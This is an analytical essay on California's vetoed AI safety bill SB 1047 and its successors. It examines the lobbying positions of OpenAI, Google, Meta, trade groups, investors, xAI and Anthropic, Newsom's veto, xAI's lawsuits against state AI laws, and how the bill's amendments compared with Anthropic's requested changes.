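Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, answered the company within days in an open letter, covered in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI's opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). They wrote that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely. They said Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed an actual regulation once it was proposed. They also rejected the argument for federal rather than state regulation, because Congress had shown no willingness to act and a later federal law could override California's.

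OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with this description of its position. It had a point, because the two men left out that it had said for over a year that it wanted federal rules. But OpenAI did not address their argument about Congress, which is harder to answer.

Kokotajlo told The Markup that in 2022 Microsoft had given a few thousand users in India an early OpenAI model without the approval that OpenAI's internal rules required. He thought SB 1047 would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. It is doubtful that the bill would have prevented it. If the best models of mid-2024 fell well below the bill's threshold, a 2022 model did too, so the safety duties would not have applied. The whistleblower clause covered smaller models, but only where an employee had reason to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The incident is better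 evidence for his general claim that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own procedures.

### Google and Meta

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported the positions in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis in the summer of 2024. Google opposed the bill unless amended, Meta had "concerns", and IBM opposed it outright. IBM's position is the easiest to explain, because Montgomery had told the Senate in 2023 that government should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

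The public quotations from Google's letters criticize SB 1047 as a whole and do not show which amendments would have won the company's support. Politico's *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024) reports that Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to legislators in June that the bill would undercut innovation without doing much about known risks. The Markup quotes Google's claim that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

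Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him as saying that no benchmarks existed for the kind of safety testing the bill required, and that industry and governments were still developing them.

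This objection would apply equally to a federal testing law, and it is hard to reconcile with Meta's promise to the White House a year earlier to test its models before release. The bill's final text also weakened the objection by letting each developer design its own tests and requiring only reasonable care. A narrower complaint remains, which is that a developer could not know in advance which tests a court would accept. Published state guidance would have reduced that uncertainty.

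Meta's objection about open models was much stronger. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models, so anyone could retrain them or remove their safeguards. The final bill still required a developer to assess what later modifications might do, including those made by strangers. The Assembly committee doubted that a developer could take responsibility for such changes. It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which is far less training than the 3 × 10^25 operations at which responsibility passed to whoever did the retraining.

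This is a real problem with the clause, and it is hard to fix by amendment. If the bill had excused developers from considering modification, a company could have released a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon, knowing that a hobbyist could remove the refusal in an afternoon. Keeping the duty might have prevented the release of some open models above the threshold. Meta and Wiener disagreed about which outcome was worse, and a company whose strategy depends on open release could hold Meta's view in good faith.

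Kevin McKinley, Meta's public policy lead for California, called SB 1047 "a really hard bill to red line and fix", the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported in mid-August. Meta restated its opposition after the bill passed, according to CalMatters. Google, Meta and Microsoft all sent lawmakers long letters, but The Markup found that the companies said little in them about the bill's whistleblower protections. Those protections were among the easiest parts of the bill to keep for a company that disliked the rest.

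### Trade groups and investors

Early drafts of SB 1047 exempted developers from most duties if they showed, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The business lobby's opposition began with this clause, and its objection was right. In June the Assembly committee quoted CalChamber's argument that the exemption was a catch-22, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The committee agreed and deleted the exemption. CalChamber had also complained that the shutdown clause covered copies outside the developer's control, and the committee rewrote the clause to exclude them.

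CalChamber kept opposing the bill. On 26 March, as leader of a coalition, it had written that AI safety was an issue "appropriately being addressed at the federal level", so it never objected only to specific clauses, though it still professed to share the bill's goal (CalChamber, 2024). On 23 August it wrote that no amendment could save the bill, and cited its members' White House commitments as a reason the bill was unnecessary. When it asked Newsom for a veto in September, it wrote that "there was no fixing this bill".

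Some of the coalition's objections in its veto request applied to an older version of the bill. The coalition complained of "unrealistic guarantees" and of liability "regardless of culpability". Earlier drafts had demanded reasonable assurance that a model was safe, but by September the general duty was reasonable care, and the attorney general had to prove a violation. A lawyer might still have worried about the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk, because it did not say that the developer had to know about the risk. A few more words would have settled that, but the coalition was no longer asking for amendments.

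In a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto, the technology trade group NetChoice (2024) disputed the bill's premise. "These harms are theoretical," it wrote, adding that nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties and that the law should target people who misuse models, not the companies that develop them. Someone who believes this should oppose a federal frontier bill too. The argument is also hard to reconcile with a one-sentence statement that industry leaders Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed in 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

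Investors campaigned hardest in public. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz launched a website that urged Californians to lobby against the bill and claimed the bill would let China take the lead in AI. The start-up incubator Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 founders, warning that developers could "go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called that "categorically false". The perjury provision in the draft at the time covered lying to the state about a model's testing, not failing to anticipate misuse, and the final bill dropped it.

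Andreessen Horowitz (2024) made its case more carefully in a letter to Wiener on 2 August, objecting to the computing threshold, the criminal penalties, liability, vague wording, the shutdown duty and the effect on open models. Most of these objections were to specific clauses, several of which legislators changed two weeks later. The firm still opposed the bill. Fortune (2024) reported at the end of August that Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and OpenAI all had registered lobbyists working on it.

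Both investors said they were defending small companies against a bill that would protect the market leaders. That claim is hard to accept given the $100 million threshold, and Transformer pointed out that both firms owned stakes in OpenAI. Among the market leaders, Anthropic came closest to supporting the bill, after legislators adopted several of the changes it had asked for.

### Newsom's veto

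Newsom had hinted at his concerns in May, when he said at an AI event that California had an obligation to lead but would put itself in a perilous position if it over-regulated. By September, the bill had the support of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it, along with Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members of Congress.

In his veto message, he wrote that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model, without considering whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about what AI systems can do and that could keep up with the technology.

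TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* describes the veto as echoing the industry's warnings that the bill would stifle AI, which is about half right. Newsom did worry about innovation, and his complaint that the bill ignored how people use a model is close to IBM's and NetChoice's argument. His call for evidence also resembles Meta's point about missing benchmarks.

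But Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument. He disagreed with those who said California had no role in regulating risks to national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted, especially if Congress did not act. He also said the state should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating, which counters the claim that the harms were too theoretical to legislate about.

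If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, as Newsom argued, a better bill would cover more developers, including the start-ups that Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz said they were protecting. None of the opponents had asked for that. The companies got the veto they had lobbied for, but several of them could not have endorsed his reason for it.

The legislature could have overridden the veto with two-thirds of each chamber. The Senate's 30 votes for the bill would have been enough, but the Assembly's 48 were six short, and neither chamber tried. Instead of signing the bill, Newsom convened a working group of academic experts on frontier models, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Li, who had opposed SB 1047, co-led the group, and Wiener drew on its report when he wrote SB 53 the following year.

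## Musk's support for SB 1047 and xAI's later record

Elon Musk backed SB 1047 even though he owned a frontier developer, xAI. On 26 August 2024 he wrote on X that it was "a tough call and will make some people upset", but that California "should probably pass" the bill. OpenAI had sent its letter of opposition on 21 August, and the Assembly voted on 28 August. Fortune called Musk's support unexpected. Legislators had already made their August amendments, so the bill he endorsed was close to the final text.

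*Elon Musk backs California's AI safety bill, citing risk to the public* (Hetzner, 2024) reproduces most of the post. Musk added that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, and The Washington Times (2024) quotes his comparison of AI with "any product/technology that is a potential risk to the public". The 20-year claim is hard to check, but in 2017 he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a rare case where regulation should come before the harm. In March 2023 he signed the open letter proposing the six-month pause that Hawley later asked Altman about. He founded xAI the same year.

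Lovely was right when he complained earlier that August that no major AI company supported the bill. After Musk's post, critics could no longer say that every AI leader who asked for regulation had resisted this bill. Google and Meta also could not easily claim that no serious developer could live with it, because Musk would have had to obey it himself and thought it worth passing. The investors who said SB 1047 would protect the market leaders had to explain why those leaders were fighting it while a newcomer's owner supported it.

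Musk expressed his support for SB 1047 in a post of his own, and qualified it with "probably". Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), which tracks developers' positions on AI laws, lists the post as xAI's only entry on the bill. xAI does not seem to have sent legislators a letter of its own.

### Why he might have backed it

The simplest explanation for Musk's support of SB 1047 is that he was worried about AI. He was on OpenAI's board when he spoke to the governors in 2017, so he was asking for rules that would have bound an organisation he helped to run. He also had a safety adviser at xAI, Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, one of the three groups that sponsored the bill.

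Others would point to his feud with OpenAI. Musk co-founded the company in 2015, fell out with Altman, and had sued it twice by the time he endorsed the bill. His endorsement came days after OpenAI opposed the bill, and it made Altman look bad. The feud could explain the timing, but it is a weaker explanation for his position because the bill would have put the same duties on xAI, a young company with a smaller staff that might have found them even harder to meet.

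A third possibility is that Musk risked little by endorsing SB 1047. The bill probably covered no model then on sale, and xAI was a year old. But Hetzner pointed out that xAI had just opened a large computing cluster in Memphis, and by mid-2026 most of the models that CSIS counted above the threshold were xAI's. Musk was buying the chips, so he had good reason to expect that the bill would soon reach his company. Still, he risked less with a post than with a company letter, which would have committed xAI's lobbyists and given legislators something to hold the company to.

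Musk's response to later bills is one way to tell these explanations apart. If he was worried about AI, he should have backed similar duties when they bound xAI, whatever OpenAI was doing. If he mainly wanted to embarrass Altman, he should have spoken up again whenever OpenAI resisted a safety law. If he backed SB 1047 because it would cost xAI little, his support should have faded as xAI's models grew past the threshold. Internal messages from August 2024 about what xAI expected the bill to cost would be better evidence than his response to later bills.

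### Frontier rules since 2024

SB 53 kept much of SB 1047 but dropped the compulsory audits and large penalties, so it should have been easy for Musk to support. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named Anthropic as the frontier developer supporting the bill. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute recorded "no public stance" from xAI on SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or federal preemption of state AI laws.

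Musk had already endorsed stricter versions of SB 53's duties by supporting SB 1047, so he had no obvious reason to withhold support from SB 53. His silence on the bill does not show that he opposed it, however. xAI has brought no known suit against SB 53, although it sued to block a California law on training data that took effect the same day, 1 January 2026.

Musk's silence on SB 53 suggests that his feud with Altman does not fully explain his support for SB 1047. OpenAI resisted SB 53 too, which gave Musk another chance to embarrass Altman, and he did not take it. The timing fits better with the idea that his support faded as the cost to xAI rose, but SB 53 would have cost xAI much less than SB 1047. His politics may matter more. He spent early 2025 working for the Trump administration, which that December ordered its lawyers to challenge state AI laws. He may still have feared AI and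 kept quiet for that reason, but if so, he gave that fear little weight once it became inconvenient.

In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill that would bind frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists xAI among the companies the draft would cover and two industry associations among its supporters. In July the draft's frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require safety plans, incident reports and review by independent verification organisations, much of what Musk had endorsed in California. xAI does not appear to have taken a public position on the draft or the bill by the end of November 2026, though it signed the voluntary White House accord in September.

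xAI has a reason to like the federal package that has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. The draft would displace state laws on how developers build models for three years. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office named the training-data law that xAI is fighting in court as one of the laws it would displace. If xAI does endorse a federal bill with that clause in it, the endorsement will be weaker evidence of concern about safety than Musk's post was.

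xAI's clearest support for frontier rules since 2024 came in Europe. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, and its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it and Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and said that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far.

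xAI's signing of the safety chapter is decent evidence that it accepts safety duties. The chapter is the most demanding of the three and applies only to the most capable models, so a company that wanted to avoid testing for severe risks would have left it out. However, signing added little to xAI's obligations, because the AI Act binds it either way, and a developer that skips a chapter has to show compliance another way.

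### The training-data suit in California

xAI drew nearly the same line in court. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they trained on, including where it came from, how much there was, and whether it contained personal information or copyrighted work. Developers do not have to reveal the model's weights or the data itself. xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect.

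xAI told the court that California's law on AI training-data transparency was too vague and took its property without compensation. It also said the law would "eviscerate" trade secrets and "gut the AI industry", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026). On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He accepted that training data could in principle be a trade secret, but found that xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reported. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their training-data summaries without suing.

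xAI appealed. When the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November, the judges seemed sceptical and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. The court had published no decision by 28 November.

None of this shows that xAI opposes frontier safety rules. AB 2013 does not require a developer to test a model or hold one back. Most of the information it requires is useful to people who want to know whether a company used their work or personal data. A company can object to telling competitors what is in its training set and still accept a duty to check whether its model helps people make weapons. Musk's own comparison somewhat weakens xAI's objection to disclosure, since governments make companies list the ingredients of food and medicine.

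Amending the law to let developers file the summary confidentially with a state agency could probably meet the trade-secret objection, because competitors would not see it. But this would defeat much of the law's purpose, because the artists and publishers it is meant to help would not see the summary either. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which describes a brief the institute filed in support of disclosure, argues that the public needs this information because a few large companies control it.

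### The suit against Colorado

Colorado's AI Act, signed in May 2024, covered systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or a place at school. It required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differences in how a system treats or affects groups, and to disclose those risks to the businesses using their systems, the public and the state's attorney general. The maximum penalty was $20,000 per violation. xAI sued on 9 April 2026, before the law had taken effect. It said the law would cover its chatbot, Grok, because employers can use it to screen CVs and mortgage brokers to process applications.

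xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) concentrates on an exception in the law. Colorado did not count it as discrimination when a company used AI to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI argued that the state was therefore telling it which kinds of discrimination to prefer, and forcing it to change what Grok says about race. It also called key terms too vague, and objected that Colorado was regulating the work of a Californian company with no offices in the state.

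The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that Colorado had agreed to. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes this as a court blocking the law, but no judge has ruled on xAI's claims. On 14 May the governor signed a narrower replacement that relies mainly on notices and takes effect in January 2027. The suit may have led the legislature to act sooner, but Colorado's governor and attorney general had been asking for changes since 2024, and a state working group had already made recommendations.

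This law has even less in common with SB 1047 than AB 2013 does. It addressed unfair decisions about individuals, and xAI's complaint about diversity would not apply to a duty to test for biological weapons. Musk and OpenAI also appear to hold nearly opposite views on what states should regulate and what they should leave to Congress. In 2024 OpenAI's Kwon wrote that states could act on bias in hiring but should leave catastrophic risk to Congress. Musk backed SB 1047, a state bill on catastrophic risk, and xAI later sued a state over a law that covered bias in hiring, among other things.

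But some of xAI's arguments would reach frontier safety laws if courts accepted them in their broadest form:

- **Free speech.** JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports xAI's claim that developing a model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. A law that makes a developer train its model to refuse certain requests also changes what the model says. Courts could limit the argument to laws that favour one political view, and much of xAI's case is about exactly that.
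- **Interstate commerce.** xAI objects that Colorado regulates development that happens elsewhere. SB 1047 would have done the same to any developer outside California, and New York's and Illinois's frontier laws do it to xAI.
- **National competition.** xAI wrote that Colorado was putting its own preferences ahead of "American AI dominance". That is closer to what OpenAI said against SB 1047 than to anything in Musk's post.

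The three questions give a fairly mild result for Colorado. Musk had asked for regulation of products that put the public at risk. Read generously, that could include a biased hiring tool, but he had never asked for the duty in Colorado's law. Removing the diversity exception would answer xAI's main complaint but not the objection about interstate commerce. A state could meet that objection only by limiting its law to conduct within its borders or by leaving the matter to Congress.

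It is not yet clear whether xAI's position will change. Under the agreement, xAI has 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules to ask the court to block the law, and it may amend its complaint to challenge the replacement. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) gives 26 October as the date of the hearing on those rules. By mid-November, the docket on the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page showed no such request. If xAI drops the case now that the law is narrower, its objection was to the old text. If it instead argues that no state may regulate a developer based elsewhere, that will be hard to reconcile with Musk's support for SB 1047, which would have regulated developers based outside California.

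## Anthropic's amendments and the argument about drafting

A company that objects to a bill's drafting can back up its objection by proposing wording it would accept. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this with SB 1047 in July 2024, when it sent the legislature a list of changes and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. Legislators made about half of the changes in August, so responses to the amended bill can show whose objections were really about the drafting.

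### Anthropic's offer

Anthropic (2024) set out its terms on 23 July in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It registered its position as "support if amended" and wrote that it did not support the bill as it stood. It did support what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that developers of the largest models should have a safety plan, that the public should get an honest account of it, and that developers should have a reason to make it work. Anthropic doubted that the private sector already had enough reason to do so.

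Anthropic wanted to replace most enforcement before harm occurred with liability afterwards. Each developer would write and publish its own safety plan, and the state would not decide what went into it. Until harm occurred, the state could act only against a developer that had no plan, ignored or lied about its plan, or created an imminent danger of catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

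Anthropic defended that liability by contrasting AI developers with laptop makers. Courts would not blame a laptop maker for an attack that a terrorist planned on its product, because the maker had no realistic way to prevent it. An AI developer can train its model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers owed a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them.

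In June, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had quoted CalChamber's opposing argument that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm. Anthropic was therefore volunteering for liability that the main business coalition wanted removed. The offer was a smaller burden than it looks, since Anthropic would pay nothing unless a catastrophe happened, but a company that only wanted a weaker bill had no need to make it.

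Legislators amended SB 1047 on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained each change in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Five of the disputed clauses show how good the drafting objections were.

### Penalties before any harm

The June draft set fines similar in size to those in the final bill, but the attorney general could seek them before anyone was hurt. Anthropic objected that safety practices were still being researched, so the state might fine companies for departing from standards that turned out to be wrong. As evidence, it said its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety framework and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch.

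This is a good reason not to let a state agency dictate the tests, but a weaker reason to hold back penalties until after a catastrophe. A company that caused a disaster on the scale the bill described might not be able to pay for it. Anthropic also suggested that its approach should appeal to people who doubt the risks, because they could skip the precautions "at their own peril", but most of the danger would fall on other people.

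Legislators limited fines to violations that cause harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, appears to have been wrong when it wrote that the attorney general could now seek a court order only after an event. Calvin describes court orders as available when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, and a week later Anthropic was still objecting that the attorney general could get one before any harm.

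On one point the amendment weakened enforcement more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act, before any harm occurred, against a developer that published no plan or misdescribed its plan. According to Calvin, the amended bill allowed no fine for either violation unless harm or imminent danger followed. The attorney general could ask a court to order the company to comply, but a company that expected only an order had less reason to comply beforehand.

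### The Frontier Model Division

The June draft proposed a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board. The Division would write safety guidance, accredit auditors, review companies' yearly certifications, charge them fees and, from 2027, adjust the computing thresholds. Anthropic called this mandate broad and vague. It warned that officials with no experience of building frontier models might harm start-ups and independent developers as well as large companies.

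Anthropic's argument was partly fair. The Assembly committee wrote that its own changes let the Division decide which companies the bill covered and how strictly to enforce it, so the committee put a board above the Division. But the Division had less power over safety plans than Anthropic's letter suggested. An earlier version of the bill told developers to *implement* official guidance, while the June draft told them only to *consider* it. The Division also could not change the $100 million cost threshold, so it could not have extended the bill to small start-ups.

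In August legislators dropped the Division and gave its three main jobs (thresholds, safety guidance and rules for auditors) to the existing Government Operations Agency. They enlarged the board to nine and added experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. This answered the worry about a powerful new regulator but did less about inexperience, since a general administrative agency would now be responsible for the same guidance. Developers who called for regulation did not all want the same kind. Altman had asked the Senate in 2023 for a new specialist regulator, which Anthropic wanted to avoid at state level.

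### "Reasonable assurance" and "reasonable care"

The June draft required a developer's safety plan to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. It defined the phrase as not meaning "full certainty or practical certainty", contrary to opponents' claim that it demanded a guarantee nobody could give.

A better objection was that "reasonable assurance" depended on whether the model was safe, while scientists could judge only the developer's precautions. If no test can give much confidence that a model is safe, a developer may be unable to provide reasonable assurance however hard it works. Legislators replaced the phrase throughout the bill with "reasonable care", which depends on whether the developer behaved as a reasonable person would have in its position. Calvin points out that this is the most common standard in existing negligence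 law, so judges already know how to apply it.

The change weakened the bill, because if every developer took the same inadequate precautions, each could argue that it did what a reasonable developer would do. Under the old wording, the state could have answered that none of them had provided reasonable assurance. The amended bill limited the damage by keeping a separate ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the summary of the final text in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). The drafting objection was partly right here, and legislators addressed it while keeping most of the duty.

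### Altered copies of a model

The June draft already made the original developer responsible for copies that other people had altered, up to the same computing threshold as the final bill. That threshold did little to address Meta's complaint about strangers' changes, because a small amount of further training can alter a model. By the committee's figures, about 200,000 tokens, or fragments of text, could start to change a model's behaviour. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many, according to leaked specifications that the committee treated as roughly right.

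In August legislators added the second condition, the $10 million spending threshold, which no agency could lower. They also clarified that training already done by someone else would not make a person a developer.

These changes protected start-ups and researchers who adapt open models, but they did not help the company that released the original. As computing became cheaper, the $10 million condition could have made the original developer responsible for more altered copies. Another amendment helped that company more by limiting the bill to harm that a model "caused or materially enabled", so a developer would not be responsible for harm by an attacker who could just as easily have built the dangerous model without its help. Meta's objection was the soundest of the five, and legislators addressed only part of it. Anthropic, which does not release its models' weights, asked for the $10 million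 line but did not ask legislators to excuse the original developer.

### Perjury

Under the June draft, a company's chief technology officer or someone more senior had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying. The company had to file another sworn certificate within 30 days of first releasing a model.

Y Combinator's warning about jail was wrong, because the clause applied only to lies. The warning had slightly more basis in the earliest drafts, which required a developer claiming an exemption to swear, before training, that its model would not have dangerous abilities. Even those drafts protected developers who reported a good-faith mistake.

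The amendment replaced sworn certificates with unsworn statements to the attorney general. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* notes that these carry less legal weight, though Calvin adds that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. Anthropic had listed the perjury provision among its minor requests and called it inessential to the bill. Legislators gave up little with the amendment, which removed the basis for the opponents' most alarming claim.

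### What legislators accepted

| Anthropic's request | What legislators did in August |
|---|---|
| **Main requests** | |
| Limit enforcement before harm to missing plans, lies and imminent danger | Accepted in part: limited fines, kept court orders |
| Count the quality of a safety plan when judging reasonable care | Accepted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted in part: moved its main jobs elsewhere |
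| Drop the rule requiring uniform prices for models and computing | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on cloud customers | Refused |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report lies or breaches of the plan | Refused |
| **Smaller requests** | |
| Remove perjury | Accepted |
| Publish a redacted plan instead of filing it with the Division | Accepted |
| Use a $10 million line for altered models | Accepted, alongside the computing threshold |
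| Stop naming deletion of a model as a remedy | Accepted |
| Demand less detail about tests in advance | Accepted in part: specific tests due before release, not before training |
| Remove whistleblower duties for contractors | Accepted in part: contractors could use the developer's own process |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Refused: kept 72 hours |
| Remove the catch-all category of critical harm | Refused |

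Wiener told TechCrunch that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed they addressed Anthropic's core concerns (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Of Anthropic's six main requests, two were accepted, two were accepted in part and two were refused.

The refusals were reasonable. A whistleblower clause limited to breaches of a company's own plan would not protect an employee who thought the plan itself was dangerously weak, and under Anthropic's scheme companies could write whatever plan they liked. Anthropic had a better case on the 72-hour reporting deadline, since preparing a report would distract staff from responding to the emergency. California's legislators accepted its view a year later, in SB 53.

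### The August letter

On 21 August Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, but added, "we are not certain of this". Its other concerns included court orders issued before any harm had occurred and the new binding rules for auditors. It expected the burdens to be manageable if the state used its powers carefully.

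Amodei never asked Newsom to sign the bill. He offered the letter to help the governor decide, and part of it gave advice on regulating AI "regardless of whether or not SB 1047 is adopted". Journalists and supporters often took the letter for an endorsement. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks* wrote that the company "broadly supports the bill", and Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gave the supporters' account, wrote that Anthropic "ultimately came out in support". Anthropic's final position is more accurately described as neutral, with a favourable assessment of the bill.

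Anthropic did not break its word, because it had promised support only if legislators accepted every request. Still, a company that believes a bill does more good than harm would normally want it to become law. Anthropic may have thought the bill was barely better than nothing, in which case it could sensibly hold out for the next one. But that is hard to reconcile with the urgency of the letter, in which Amodei warned that serious misuse could come within one to three years. He also doubted that Congress would act in time, although he accepted that the subject might in theory belong there. OpenAI, in a letter sent the same day, used the argument for federal regulation to oppose the bill.

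Whatever its motives, Anthropic made its position easier to check than its competitors did. Outsiders could compare its requests with the bill's final text line by line, which was impossible with OpenAI's letter because it requested no changes. The two former OpenAI researchers who criticised their old employer that month praised Anthropic for raising specific concerns, suggesting changes, and then judging the result to be positive and feasible.

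### Who else changed position

No other major opponent changed its position. OpenAI, Google, Meta and CalChamber stayed opposed, though legislators had already fixed several of the clauses CalChamber complained about. Musk endorsed the bill after the amendments, but he had no known earlier position on it.

Some opponents had described their objections in terms of drafting. Andreessen Horowitz wrote on 2 August that the bill "as currently drafted" would not achieve its goals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), dated a week after the amendments, opposed the bill "as drafted" and acknowledged that government had an "important and appropriate role" in regulating AI. But it objected that the requirements were premature and duplicated federal work, and a state legislator could not fix either problem by redrafting.

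Meta made both kinds of objection. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, which follows media law, Sherman complained about open models and missing standards but also about "regulatory fragmentation". The August amendments partly addressed Meta's complaint about open models, but only abandoning the California bill could have resolved the one about fragmentation.

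The congressional opponents were more open about where they disagreed. On 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) thanked the bill's author and the Assembly for adding "flexibility and clarity", but still opposed the bill because they saw substantial problems with its "underlying construct".

Google's position, "oppose unless amended", is the hardest to judge. It invited negotiation, and legislators had worked from Anthropic's list of changes, not Google's. If Google's requests went unanswered, it had no reason to change its stance. But a company that wants credit for objecting to a bill's drafting has to tell the public which changes would have satisfied it, and Google did not do so in its published statements.

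The drafting defence therefore holds well for Anthropic but poorly for CalChamber, which got several of the changes it had asked for and kept the same position. OpenAI never relied on this defence.

### What the amendments cost and what they won

Critics of the August deal complain that Wiener weakened his bill to satisfy a company that then declined to endorse it. A week before the changes, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) called the existing bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The amended bill fell short of that standard, though Bengio and Hinton kept supporting it.

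The June draft would also have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model. The certificate would have worked like a licence at the point of release, though a private auditor would have issued it. This was the closest any version of the bill came to what Altman had proposed in 2023. The final bill instead required yearly audits from 2026, two years sooner, but release no longer depended on them, and Anthropic noted that companies would not have to adopt the auditors' recommendations. Anthropic's July letter had not asked to replace the certificates with audits, so critics should not count the change among the concessions Anthropic won.

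Defenders of the amendments can point to real faults that legislators removed. The old bill required uniform prices, which had nothing to do with catastrophes. It also required developers to specify their tests before they had a model to test, and it could have made them liable for attacks using altered copies of their model, even if the attackers gained nothing from the original. These faults made the bill harder to defend and more open to legal challenge.

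It is less clear that the amendments made the bill more likely to pass. They came as the bill left the Appropriations Committee, where many bills die, and Wiener may have needed them to get it through. But nine senators voted against the amended version, up from one against the stronger version in May. The added opposition probably reflects a summer of lobbying more than anything in the text. The amendments did not regain those senators' votes, and Newsom vetoed the bill for reasons that had little to do with the clauses legislators had just changed.

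The critics' complaint is partly about bargaining. Anthropic said in advance that half the changes might not be enough, and Wiener accepted some of them without getting a promise of support. Sponsors who want an endorsement could accept amendments only in exchange for one. The amendments were mostly defensible, and the losses that matter are the fines for dishonesty and the auditor's certificate.

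### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Anthropic did endorse Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It still preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but wrote that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had expressed the same view to Newsom a year earlier.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is good evidence that the company will support a binding law, but it accepted much less than it had called for a year earlier. In August 2024, Amodei wrote that transparency alone was not enough, because companies could declare "very weak" practices and face only public disapproval. He called stronger incentives essential and suggested providing them through liability, private regulators or insurance. SB 53 has none of these. Its fines are far smaller than SB 1047's, and a developer can comply by publishing a weak plan and following it. Anthropic may reasonably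 have decided to take what was available after SB 1047 was vetoed, but by its own 2024 standard the law was incomplete.

Anthropic's explanation in 2025 was also unfair to SB 1047. The company praised SB 53 for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". Yet in 2024 it had described the safety plans in the amended SB 1047 as flexible, and the bill left the details to the companies. The phrase fits the spring 2024 draft much better than the bill Newsom vetoed, although the auditing rules might have become prescriptive in time.

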